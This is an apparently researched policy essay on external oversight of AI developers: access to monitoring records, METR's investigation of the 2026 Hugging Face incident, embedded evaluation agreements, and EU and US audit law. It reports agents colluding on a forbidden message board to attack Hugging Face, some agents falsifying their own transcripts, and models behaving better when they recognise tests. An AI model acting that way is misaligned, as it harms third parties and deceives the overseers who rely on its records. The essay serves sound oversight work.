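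To find rare and serious events, the body needs live search, which lets it run its own queries on the full store and follow up on what it finds. A random sample of 3,000 from the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched would almost certainly have missed the handful of incidents it was looking for. Random samples are still useful to a body with live search, because people search only for what they can think of.

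Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes that external evaluators get access equivalent to that of the company's internal evaluators, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works equally well. Apollo would benefit from this rule, but it is sensible because the company knows what the records contain and so should have to justify giving less access. For monitoring data, the rule would give external evaluators the same search tools that the developer's own investigators use. Transluce has much less access than that, since it can consult only material OpenAI has approved in advance.

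Apollo's main concern is that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better in them. In an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when researchers removed the model's reasoning about being tested. An oversight body therefore has reason to want records of ordinary use, where a model has less cause to suspect a test. Even complete transcripts can miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the model mentioned its suspicion at a rate of only 0.8 per cent.

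A random sample, with a right to ask for more, is probably enough for routine checks. After a serious incident, the body needs live search or something close to it.

### Testing whether the records are complete

A random sample from an incomplete list represents only what the developer kept. An oversight body can test the list for gaps in several ways.

The oversight body can check for missing records by comparing counts from separate systems, which are unlikely to match unless both are complete. A developer's billing system or servers record how many requests its models handled, and the monitoring store should contain roughly that many. Similarly, comparing the number of exchanges with the number of alerts could have exposed the failure of Anthropic's bioweapon safeguards on its contractors' platforms.

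A body can also check the store against events it knows about independently. If a member of the public has complained about a conversation, or another company has recorded an attack by the developer's agents, the store should contain the matching transcript. Any missing transcript needs an explanation, and the share of these transcripts that the body finds gives an estimate of how complete the store is.

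Tamper-evident logs let an oversight body detect later changes to records. The system gives each record a fingerprint, a short code computed from the record's contents and the previous record's fingerprint: *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ), where *r*ᵢ is the record and H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. If someone alters or deletes an old record, every later fingerprint changes. The oversight body saves the latest fingerprint, say once a day, and can later recompute the chain and compare it with its saved copies, which the developer can't change. But this can't reveal a conversation that nobody logged or a record that was false from the start.

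The access log shows whether anyone opened, exported or deleted records shortly before the body arrived. The body can test the log by looking for its own searches. If those are missing, other people's searches may be missing too.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much difference these checks can make. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, study the agents' behaviour on its premises. They planned to stay two days and ended up spending six, over three visits:

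| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message-board records | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more at their request | A partial set, then the full 1.2 million entries late on the last day | Nothing with confidence, because they did not know how complete the records were |
| 5–6 August | The same set, about 285 in all | The full set | The transcripts covered a minority of the attack |
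| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in all | The full set | The transcripts covered the vast majority of the agents' activity on the board |

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. To test that selection, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced 25 per cent. Allowing for matches that the search missed, METR estimates that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity, though it does not accuse OpenAI of hiding anything.

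For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every transcript that mentioned the message board, a simpler rule similar to one METR had proposed. The researchers traced another 100 random messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more, and failed to trace one. METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. A sample of 100 can't quite establish that alone, since one miss is compatible with a true figure of about 95%, but it is a large improvement on 30.

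The additional transcripts changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The researchers learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, after an earlier search for deception had missed it. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, though subtler ones would have been harder to spot. A tamper-evident log would not have revealed the falsification, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them.

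METR also can't rule out that agents had altered the message board's contents before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, though it thinks this unlikely. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board.

METR had no right to any of this access. On 3 August it asked for a much broader set of records, but OpenAI preferred to go ahead with the existing ones, saying that the rest would take substantial time to assemble. METR agreed on condition that its report would describe the gaps. Nine days later OpenAI confirmed how low the coverage was and offered the larger set. The prospect of a published report describing those gaps may have helped. An evaluator with no legal power to demand records has few other ways to persuade a company to share them.

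OpenAI also set the dates the researchers could examine, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its investigation were out of scope. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run every model involved, and searches of the training data. The researchers got nearly complete transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. How the behaviour arose in training was also outside the agreed scope.

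OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that METR's outside assessment informed the company's analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Agreement between the two reports is not fully independent confirmation, because both draw on OpenAI's records and OpenAI's report also draws on METR's assessment.

### When AI agents do the reading

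The researchers could not have read the transcripts themselves in the time they had. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If each were only one million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one and more than 30 working years for all 1,300. Instead, the researchers had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts, and then spot-checked what the agents reported.

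The AI readers made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, and the AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents had approved the change.

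Another drawback of using GPT-5.6 Sol as an investigator was that about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but is not confident that it would have detected them. A model from another company would be less likely to share Sol's blind spots, but OpenAI would have to let a competitor's model read its trade secrets, unless it could run that model on machines it controls.

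The AI readers also produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers did not have time to absorb much of the output from at least three of the twelve searches. An oversight body that uses AI readers should have people read a random sample of transcripts in full, so that it can estimate how often the AI readers are wrong.

Meaningful access also depended on computing power. METR, which takes no fee from developers, used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI also raised the researchers' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Without that help, the researchers would have had no practical way to get through the records they were allowed to see.

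### Objections to wide access

Security is a serious objection, because approved outsiders have been the source of leaks before. Hurel and colleagues recall that in February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen the digital keys of a chatbot connected to companies' Salesforce accounts and used them to copy large volumes of customer data. The second case is closer to live search, where one stolen login could expose all the stored data.

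Hurel and colleagues recommend controls for this. Evaluators can work in an environment that doesn't let them export anything. Developers can screen evaluators and grant more sensitive access only to those with higher clearance. The two sides can log each session and review the log. These measures would have made both leaks less likely, although clearance takes time and could give the developer another veto over individual evaluators.

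If the developer can read an evaluator's session log as searches happen, it learns what the evaluator suspects and can prepare its answer. One solution is to record every search but let the developer read the log only after the evaluator has reported, unless an automatic check detects something like a mass download.

On-site work reduces the risk of leaks but makes reports somewhat less accurate. The METR and Redwood researchers wrote much of their report after leaving OpenAI's premises, and say in several places that they could no longer check a detail. A short return visit before publication would let researchers check most of these details. Wide access also takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to find records and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate the work, as companies do for assessments in other industries.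 They also discuss secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments that let outsiders analyse data without seeing all of it, but think these need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

Trade secrets are a better reason to restrict what evaluators publish than to restrict what they read. OpenAI let METR's researchers read about 1,300 transcripts that it said were unredacted, but allowed them to quote only 30 snippets of the agents' raw reasoning. They paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. METR writes that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also admits that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, which affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for both assurances, but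 they know far more than they would if OpenAI had withheld the transcripts.

Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, and the Hugging Face investigation barely tested it, because the transcripts recorded agents working on a test rather than customers talking to a chatbot. A developer can replace names and account numbers in users' conversations with codes before an outsider reads them. If each user keeps the same code, a reviewer can still follow one person's conversations over several months. But people also reveal who they are by mentioning an employer, an illness or a street, and software that removes all such details may also remove what the reviewer needs to judge a threat.

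De-identified records are also useless for some checks. A reviewer who saw only two unrelated codes could not have connected Van Rootselaar's two ChatGPT accounts. A reasonable compromise is to start with de-identified records and let a few cleared reviewers see the original of a particular conversation if they record a reason in the access log. Reviewers would then never see most users' names alongside their conversations, and the body could still investigate cases where identity matters.

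## What do the evaluation agreements of 2026 allow?

By December 2026, several outside evaluators had agreements to read internal records that AI developers had generally kept private. The terms were narrower than the companies' chief executives had promised in September.

### The September promises

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing the company to letting in embedded evaluators. The newsletter thezvi describes this as a pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to match the commitment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as saying that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

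The Accord on Super Intelligence, a White House document that both companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. ITPro reports that OpenAI says it agreed in the accord "to independent assessments of our safety controls".

The accord is much easier to keep than Altman's promise. A company could plausibly satisfy the accord by letting an auditor read a set of documents in a meeting room. Altman's promise of "employee-like access" is tougher because OpenAI's own staff know what an employee can open, search and ask about. When OpenAI announced its first agreements in November, it linked them to the accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Thezvi reads this as an apparent retreat but hopes the pilots will lead to the stronger commitment.

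The case for employee-level access is mostly about timing. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Before release, a model used only inside the company might already run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs, which outsiders can't learn by testing the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work, but its argument about timing is still sound.

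### Anthropic's arrangements

Accenture is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator and does the work through Faculty, an AI company it owns. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one paid evaluation, but an unwelcome report could also endanger its joint business group with Anthropic.

Under Anthropic's rule for firms new to its models, the company can approve their reports. If it applies this rule to Faculty, Faculty may have less editorial freedom than Amodei promised.

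Anthropic has also given access to METR, which works unpaid. In early November METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic's use of AI speeds up the development of new models. According to NPR, the report worried people in the field about how close the top companies are to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help, and some called for regulation. So an unpaid evaluator can publish findings about Anthropic that matter to the public, but it is less clear how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that accused it of a serious mistake.

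### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in ITPro), including saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible.

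The table lists the main terms, mostly as OpenAI and the assessors have described them. The entry on Transluce's contact with staff comes from Mother Jones. An agreement may still include a term marked with a dash, because OpenAI also has general protocols for embedded assessments.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a separate test of monitors, agreed provisionally | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying models' internals |
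| Monitoring records | Flagged behaviours, records of training interventions, reasoning traces from training | Misalignment monitoring records and transcripts from that run | Many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, raw reasoning traces | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Staff | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | — | Researchers OpenAI has approved in advance | — |
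| Payment | — | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | — |
| Attestation | Needed to publish what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | — | — | — |
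| Disputes | — | — | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | — |
| Cooling-off period | General protocol | General protocol | General protocol | General protocol |

All four assessments concern models during training and internal use, not customers' conversations. An assessor working under these terms would have no obvious way to learn of an alert like the one on Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, or of the reviewers' decision not to call the police.

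METR appears to have the most freedom to follow its own leads. OpenAI has opened its largest run to date of reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for what it does well. According to OpenAI's text in thezvi, METR would set its own priorities within that run and decide what to search for. It can query saved versions of the model and read both transcripts and the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitors. That combination is valuable because METR can look for bad behaviour in transcripts that raised no alert and learn what the monitors missed. This freedom is limited to that run and would not help METR with a problem that arose in another.

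Apollo's task is harder than its access may allow. Its team is to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Someone reading a model's reasoning would be able to detect subversion.

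One transcript could disprove the third claim, but to confirm it, Apollo would have to search nearly all the records of internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Under those conditions, Apollo might report that it found no subversion in the records it saw, which would not establish that models have not attempted subversion.

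Transluce has published the fullest terms of the four. Its six-week evaluation begins in early December and covers a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the embedded staff beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can request more access during the evaluation, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI granted or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

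The biggest restriction on Transluce is that it can study an internal-only model but can't publish results about it. Suppose OpenAI's evaluations work well on released models but fail on the newest internal-only model, which has learned to recognise them. The public report would cover only the released models, so it could be accurate in every detail and still give false reassurance. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a real safeguard, because directors who receive a written warning can't later claim they didn't know about it, but the public can't tell whether they act on it.

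The same committee is the final level of appeal for disagreements about access and redactions, and Transluce can approach it directly if OpenAI's executives don't resolve a complaint. Transluce describes the committee as independent, and directors may well be more receptive than the managers whose work is under review. But the directors are still part of OpenAI's structure, so an assessor whose appeal fails can only complain publicly, within the limits of the agreement.

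Goodfire's arrangement looks more like technical help than outside scrutiny. OpenAI writes that its own researchers are the "primary audience" and will use the findings to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Thezvi compares this to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Such work may make models safer, but it should count for less as evidence of an independent check.

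OpenAI's general protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which restrict where an assessor can work after the assessment. A cooling-off period protects assessors' independence if it covers jobs at OpenAI, because they then can't hope that a favorable report will quickly lead to an offer. One that covers only jobs at OpenAI's competitors protects trade secrets instead.

Another general protocol is the set of principles OpenAI proposed for assessors in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they include time to fix problems before findings are published, which OpenAI calls responsible disclosure. Publishing a way to evade a monitor straight away would help attackers. But there is much less reason to wait if the finding is that OpenAI ignored its own alerts, and a long delay could keep customers from learning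 this until after the model's release.

### What a redaction does to a finding

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone could detect subversive reasoning. Each will list the questions that Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, even if it supports the report's conclusions, and Apollo can then explain the effect of the removal.

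This can remove much of the evidence for a finding, as an invented example shows. Suppose Apollo reads 400 transcripts from a training run, finds 12 in which the model switched off a monitor and then received a high reward, and concludes that training sometimes rewarded subversion. OpenAI asks Apollo to remove the transcripts, the task description and the numbers, all of which reveal how OpenAI trains models.

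The conclusion stays in the report, but readers can no longer check it. The model may have disabled the monitor to avoid being caught, or it may have run a routine clean-up command that happened to stop the monitor too. The transcripts might show which, but without them readers have to trust Apollo's judgement. Without the numbers, they also can't tell whether "sometimes" means 12 cases in 400 or 200 in 400. Readers would at least know from Apollo's explanation that the report is incomplete and that the missing evidence bears on how serious the problem is.

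If OpenAI withholds transcripts from the public but lets Apollo read them, one outside party has still checked the finding, and Apollo's researchers can defend it to OpenAI's staff. If OpenAI withholds them from Apollo too, Apollo may never discover that there was anything to find.

### What a declined attestation does

According to Apollo's announcement, which Thezvi reproduces, Apollo may publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides an attestation. An attestation is a formal statement by OpenAI confirming a fact that an evaluator learned informally. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

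Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that the monitors were off for the first two weeks of a training run. Apollo then has three ways forward:

- It can look in the records. If the alert log is empty for those weeks and the server logs confirm that the monitors weren't running, Apollo can publish the finding without mentioning the engineer.
- It can ask OpenAI to attest. If OpenAI agrees, the evidence becomes stronger than the engineer's remark, because the company has put its name to it.
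- If the logs lie outside the agreed access and OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only the refusal and its consequences. It might write that it could not establish whether the monitors covered the whole run.

In the last case the finding itself disappears. "The monitors were off for two weeks" becomes "we could not confirm that the monitors were always on", which sounds like a routine caveat. Readers of a redacted report usually still get the conclusion, with less evidence for it, but a declined attestation can leave them with no conclusion. They also can't tell whether OpenAI refused because the engineer was wrong or right.

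The rule is reasonable because people misremember, exaggerate and talk about systems they don't work on, and a report that presented their unconfirmed remarks as fact would deserve little trust. Employees might also speak less freely if any remark could appear in print. But the rule lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm facts that may embarrass it. OpenAI has agreed not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, but the attestation terms that thezvi quotes contain no such limit on refusals. If OpenAI had to answer by a fixed date and give a reason, its refusals would be easier to interpret.

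The right to establish a finding independently is therefore very valuable if Apollo can open the relevant records. Apollo can then learn from an employee's remark where to look and find the evidence itself, without needing OpenAI's confirmation.

### The edit to METR's gpt-oss review

A case from 2025 shows a publication review in practice. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI retrained the model and tested the result on biology, chemistry and hacking. It then asked outside reviewers, including METR, whether its method was good enough.

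METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to send its post to OpenAI "for review and approval". OpenAI wanted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve its tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, so a test that needed two months was out of scope even if it was important to the review. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

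METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR counts eight, probably because it considers one of the urgent recommendations only partly addressed. The review led to better testing. For example, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overestimated performance, then reran every model on it.

METR considered one recommendation only partly addressed. It had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High" capability, a danger threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning limits fixed before the tests, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

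OpenAI asked METR for one material edit, the removal of a comparison between the published research paper and an earlier draft, because it considers unreleased drafts confidential. METR had made the comparison while discussing how OpenAI responded to this recommendation. METR removed it and writes in a footnote that its conclusions and takeaways did not change.

The published review still criticises OpenAI for not explaining its thresholds, but the edit removed evidence about the one urgent recommendation that remained in dispute. Readers can't see what changed between the draft and the final paper, so they can't judge whether OpenAI became more or less open about its criteria as release approached. A general rule about drafts may have been the only reason for the request, but such a rule can still remove evidence on a point where an evaluator and a developer disagree.

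Readers know about the edit only because METR disclosed it. The 2026 agreements are better in this respect. Transluce has editorial control and gives OpenAI an advance copy. OpenAI can request redactions, which is a weaker power than approving the full text, as it did with METR's review. Apollo and Transluce can also tell readers when restrictions have affected their conclusions.

### The October dismissals

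The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang in October 2026 could also make these agreements less effective, because staff could become more careful about talking to outsiders even without knowing who is right.

Apollo's terms are another reason to be careful. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reports. OpenAI would know about the conversation before it took place, and a later request for an attestation might reveal what the employee had said. When only two or three engineers work on a monitor, a question about it may identify the source.

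A company has reasons to control such conversations, since an employee may reveal something unrelated to the assessment or may not know which projects the assessors have clearance to discuss. But the employees with most to tell an assessor may be those who disagree with their managers, and this procedure will discourage them most. Private conversations are one of the conditions in the evaluators' open letter of September, and these terms appear to rule them out.

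### How the terms compare with an employee's access

Critics of the agreements mostly base their arguments on Altman's own statements. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. She asked readers to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

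The lack of access to Slack may be an important limit. A monitoring record shows that a reviewer closed an alert, while the reviewer's messages might show that three colleagues objected, or that the team was closing alerts in bulk before a deadline. Conversations with employees help for a similar reason. As Von Arx says, "They tell you what you're missing." A company's messages also contain legal advice and personal matters that no evaluator needs to see, which is a good argument for excluding some channels but a weak one for excluding all of them.

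Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. It also points to METR's October proposal that independent evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The magazine also objects to the word "collaborations", which OpenAI and the assessors use for the pilots. That complaint is weaker, because an assessor needs practical help from the company's staff, and a courteous relationship doesn't prove a lack of independence.

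The assessors largely agree that their access is limited. Transluce writes that its own is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step when it was announced, but by early December it was openly complaining about its access. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, described the scope OpenAI allowed as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

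If Meinke's description is right, even Apollo's first claim will be hard to assess. Apollo could examine whether one stage of training rewarded subversion, but a model might learn the behaviour at a different stage, and another model might be trained differently. His complaint is also limited evidence in OpenAI's favour, because Apollo seems able to criticise the arrangement while its pilot is still running. It secured the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency". Under a stricter nondisclosure agreement, the public might have learned of the problem only from a vague final report, if at all.

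OpenAI has responded to the critics. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for important safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects "to deepen these relationships over time". OpenAI also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

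The point about standards is partly right, because evaluators and developers have not settled on common rules. A company that has never hosted outside researchers for months at a time also has good reason to start carefully. OpenAI will probably learn more from a pilot with four organisations than from another year of negotiation. Thezvi similarly welcomes the agreements because nobody was forcing OpenAI to make them.

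Evaluators had already published an open letter on minimum conditions two months earlier. Transluce will document its pilot using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for evaluators' operating conditions. OpenAI could tell what Altman had promised without an industry standard, because it already decides what its own employees can see.

The promise to deepen access is easier to test. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot in early 2027 with a more complete assessment that has broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. If OpenAI intends to move towards Altman's pledge, the new terms should let Transluce publish results about internal-only models and speak to employees without prior approval.

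## When can the law compel access or license the checkers?

An AI developer that has only promised access can narrow, delay or withdraw it, and the evaluator can do little except complain. When the law requires access, a developer that refuses faces a penalty, and someone else has the final say on what the duty covers. How much this helps depends on which records the duty covers and who checks them. In the European Union, a public authority can already demand information from developers. The American laws of 2026 rely mostly on private checkers, and the first compulsory audits begin in 2028.

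### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules, mainly through its AI Office:

1. Under Article 91, it can request the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give a purpose and a deadline.
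2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts for this, and it can require access to the model by technical means, including to source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include refusing a request and, intentionally or through negligence, giving an incomplete or misleading answer.

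The penalty for incomplete answers would have mattered in the Hugging Face investigation. If the Commission had asked for all the transcripts and received only OpenAI's incomplete first set, OpenAI would have had to explain why the omission wasn't negligent.

The Act doesn't name transcripts or alerts, but "any additional information" is broad enough to include them when they bear on a legal duty, such as the duty to track, document and report serious incidents. The Commission could therefore ask for the records of agents that took part in an attack. Permanent live search of everything a developer stores would be harder to justify, because each request needs a stated purpose. Requests about internal-only models could also lead to disputes, because the Act's duties generally apply to models on the EU market.

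Outsiders may not learn when the Commission uses these powers. Articles 91 and 92 don't require it to announce a request, and the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If no case becomes public, the Commission may have made no requests, or it may have made them privately and received everything it wanted.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. They can skip the external test if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could reward a developer for offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

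Signatories also promise that, after release, they will give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its reasoning traces, and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Evaluators can use this access to run new tests, but not to read records of how customers or the developer's staff have used the model. They could therefore learn that a model will help plan an attack, but not whether anyone has asked it to.

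### Three state laws and a federal bill

Illinois passed the first American law requiring AI developers to hire an outside auditor, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) imposes this duty on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

In September 2026, California instead passed one law to designate independent verification organisations (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) and another to register AI auditors (CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). Neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or an auditor. California's and New York's existing frontier AI laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that this is a policy commitment developers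 write themselves.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would require large developers to have an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, the document that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

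| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the checker | Nobody; the developer hires a competent auditor | The state's Government Operations Agency designates verification organisations | Nobody; auditors register with the same agency | A new Under Secretary of Commerce licenses verification organisations; developers hire their own compliance auditors |
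| Conflicts barred | A financial interest of either party in the other; pay that depends on the result | Pay that depends on the result; dependence on the developer's management or operations | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; seeking a job with the client during the audit | Verification organisations must show independence from the AI industry; compliance auditors and developers can't have a financial interest in each other |
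| Records the checker may see | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | No right of access | No right of access, but the audit report must describe gaps in access | For verification organisations, unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time |
| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | The agency's criteria; the organisations report to the state on their methods and funding | Auditors' registration details; the audit report goes to the client | The redacted compliance audit |
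| When duties begin | 1 January 2028 | The agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | Compliance audits one year after enactment |

California may go further. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. The group was due to report in November 2026 but had apparently not published its recommendations by early December.

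### What a licence adds

The three kinds of approval in the table differ greatly in strength. California's registry is the weakest. It publicly lists who each auditor is and what standards it claims to follow, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The agency can remove an auditor for breaking the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem. Members of the public can report misconduct, and an auditor can't retaliate against its employees for doing so.

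AB 1405 also became weaker as it moved through the legislature. An earlier draft barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final text bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so someone could write a favourable report and join the developer as soon as the audit ends. The final text keeps a 12-month rule for moves in the other direction, so an auditor can't assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the client during the previous year. That rule is sensible, but it covers only conflicts of interest from a past job, and the hope of a future job may create an equally strong one.

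Designation under SB 813 involves more judgement. The agency must consider an organisation's expertise, its conflicts of interest, and whether the developer controls its conclusions. It must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after misleading audit reports or lapses in cybersecurity. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls this a "first-in-the-nation framework", which is fair, though developers don't have to take part.

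A developer might still hire a designated organisation because of SB 813's provision on lawsuits. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A developer facing many lawsuits may think that evidence is worth the cost of an audit. It would then want a report that looks good in court, and the organisation would know this.

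The FRONTIER Act gives verification organisations the strongest reason to be strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if the models it verified failed to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not make that correction.

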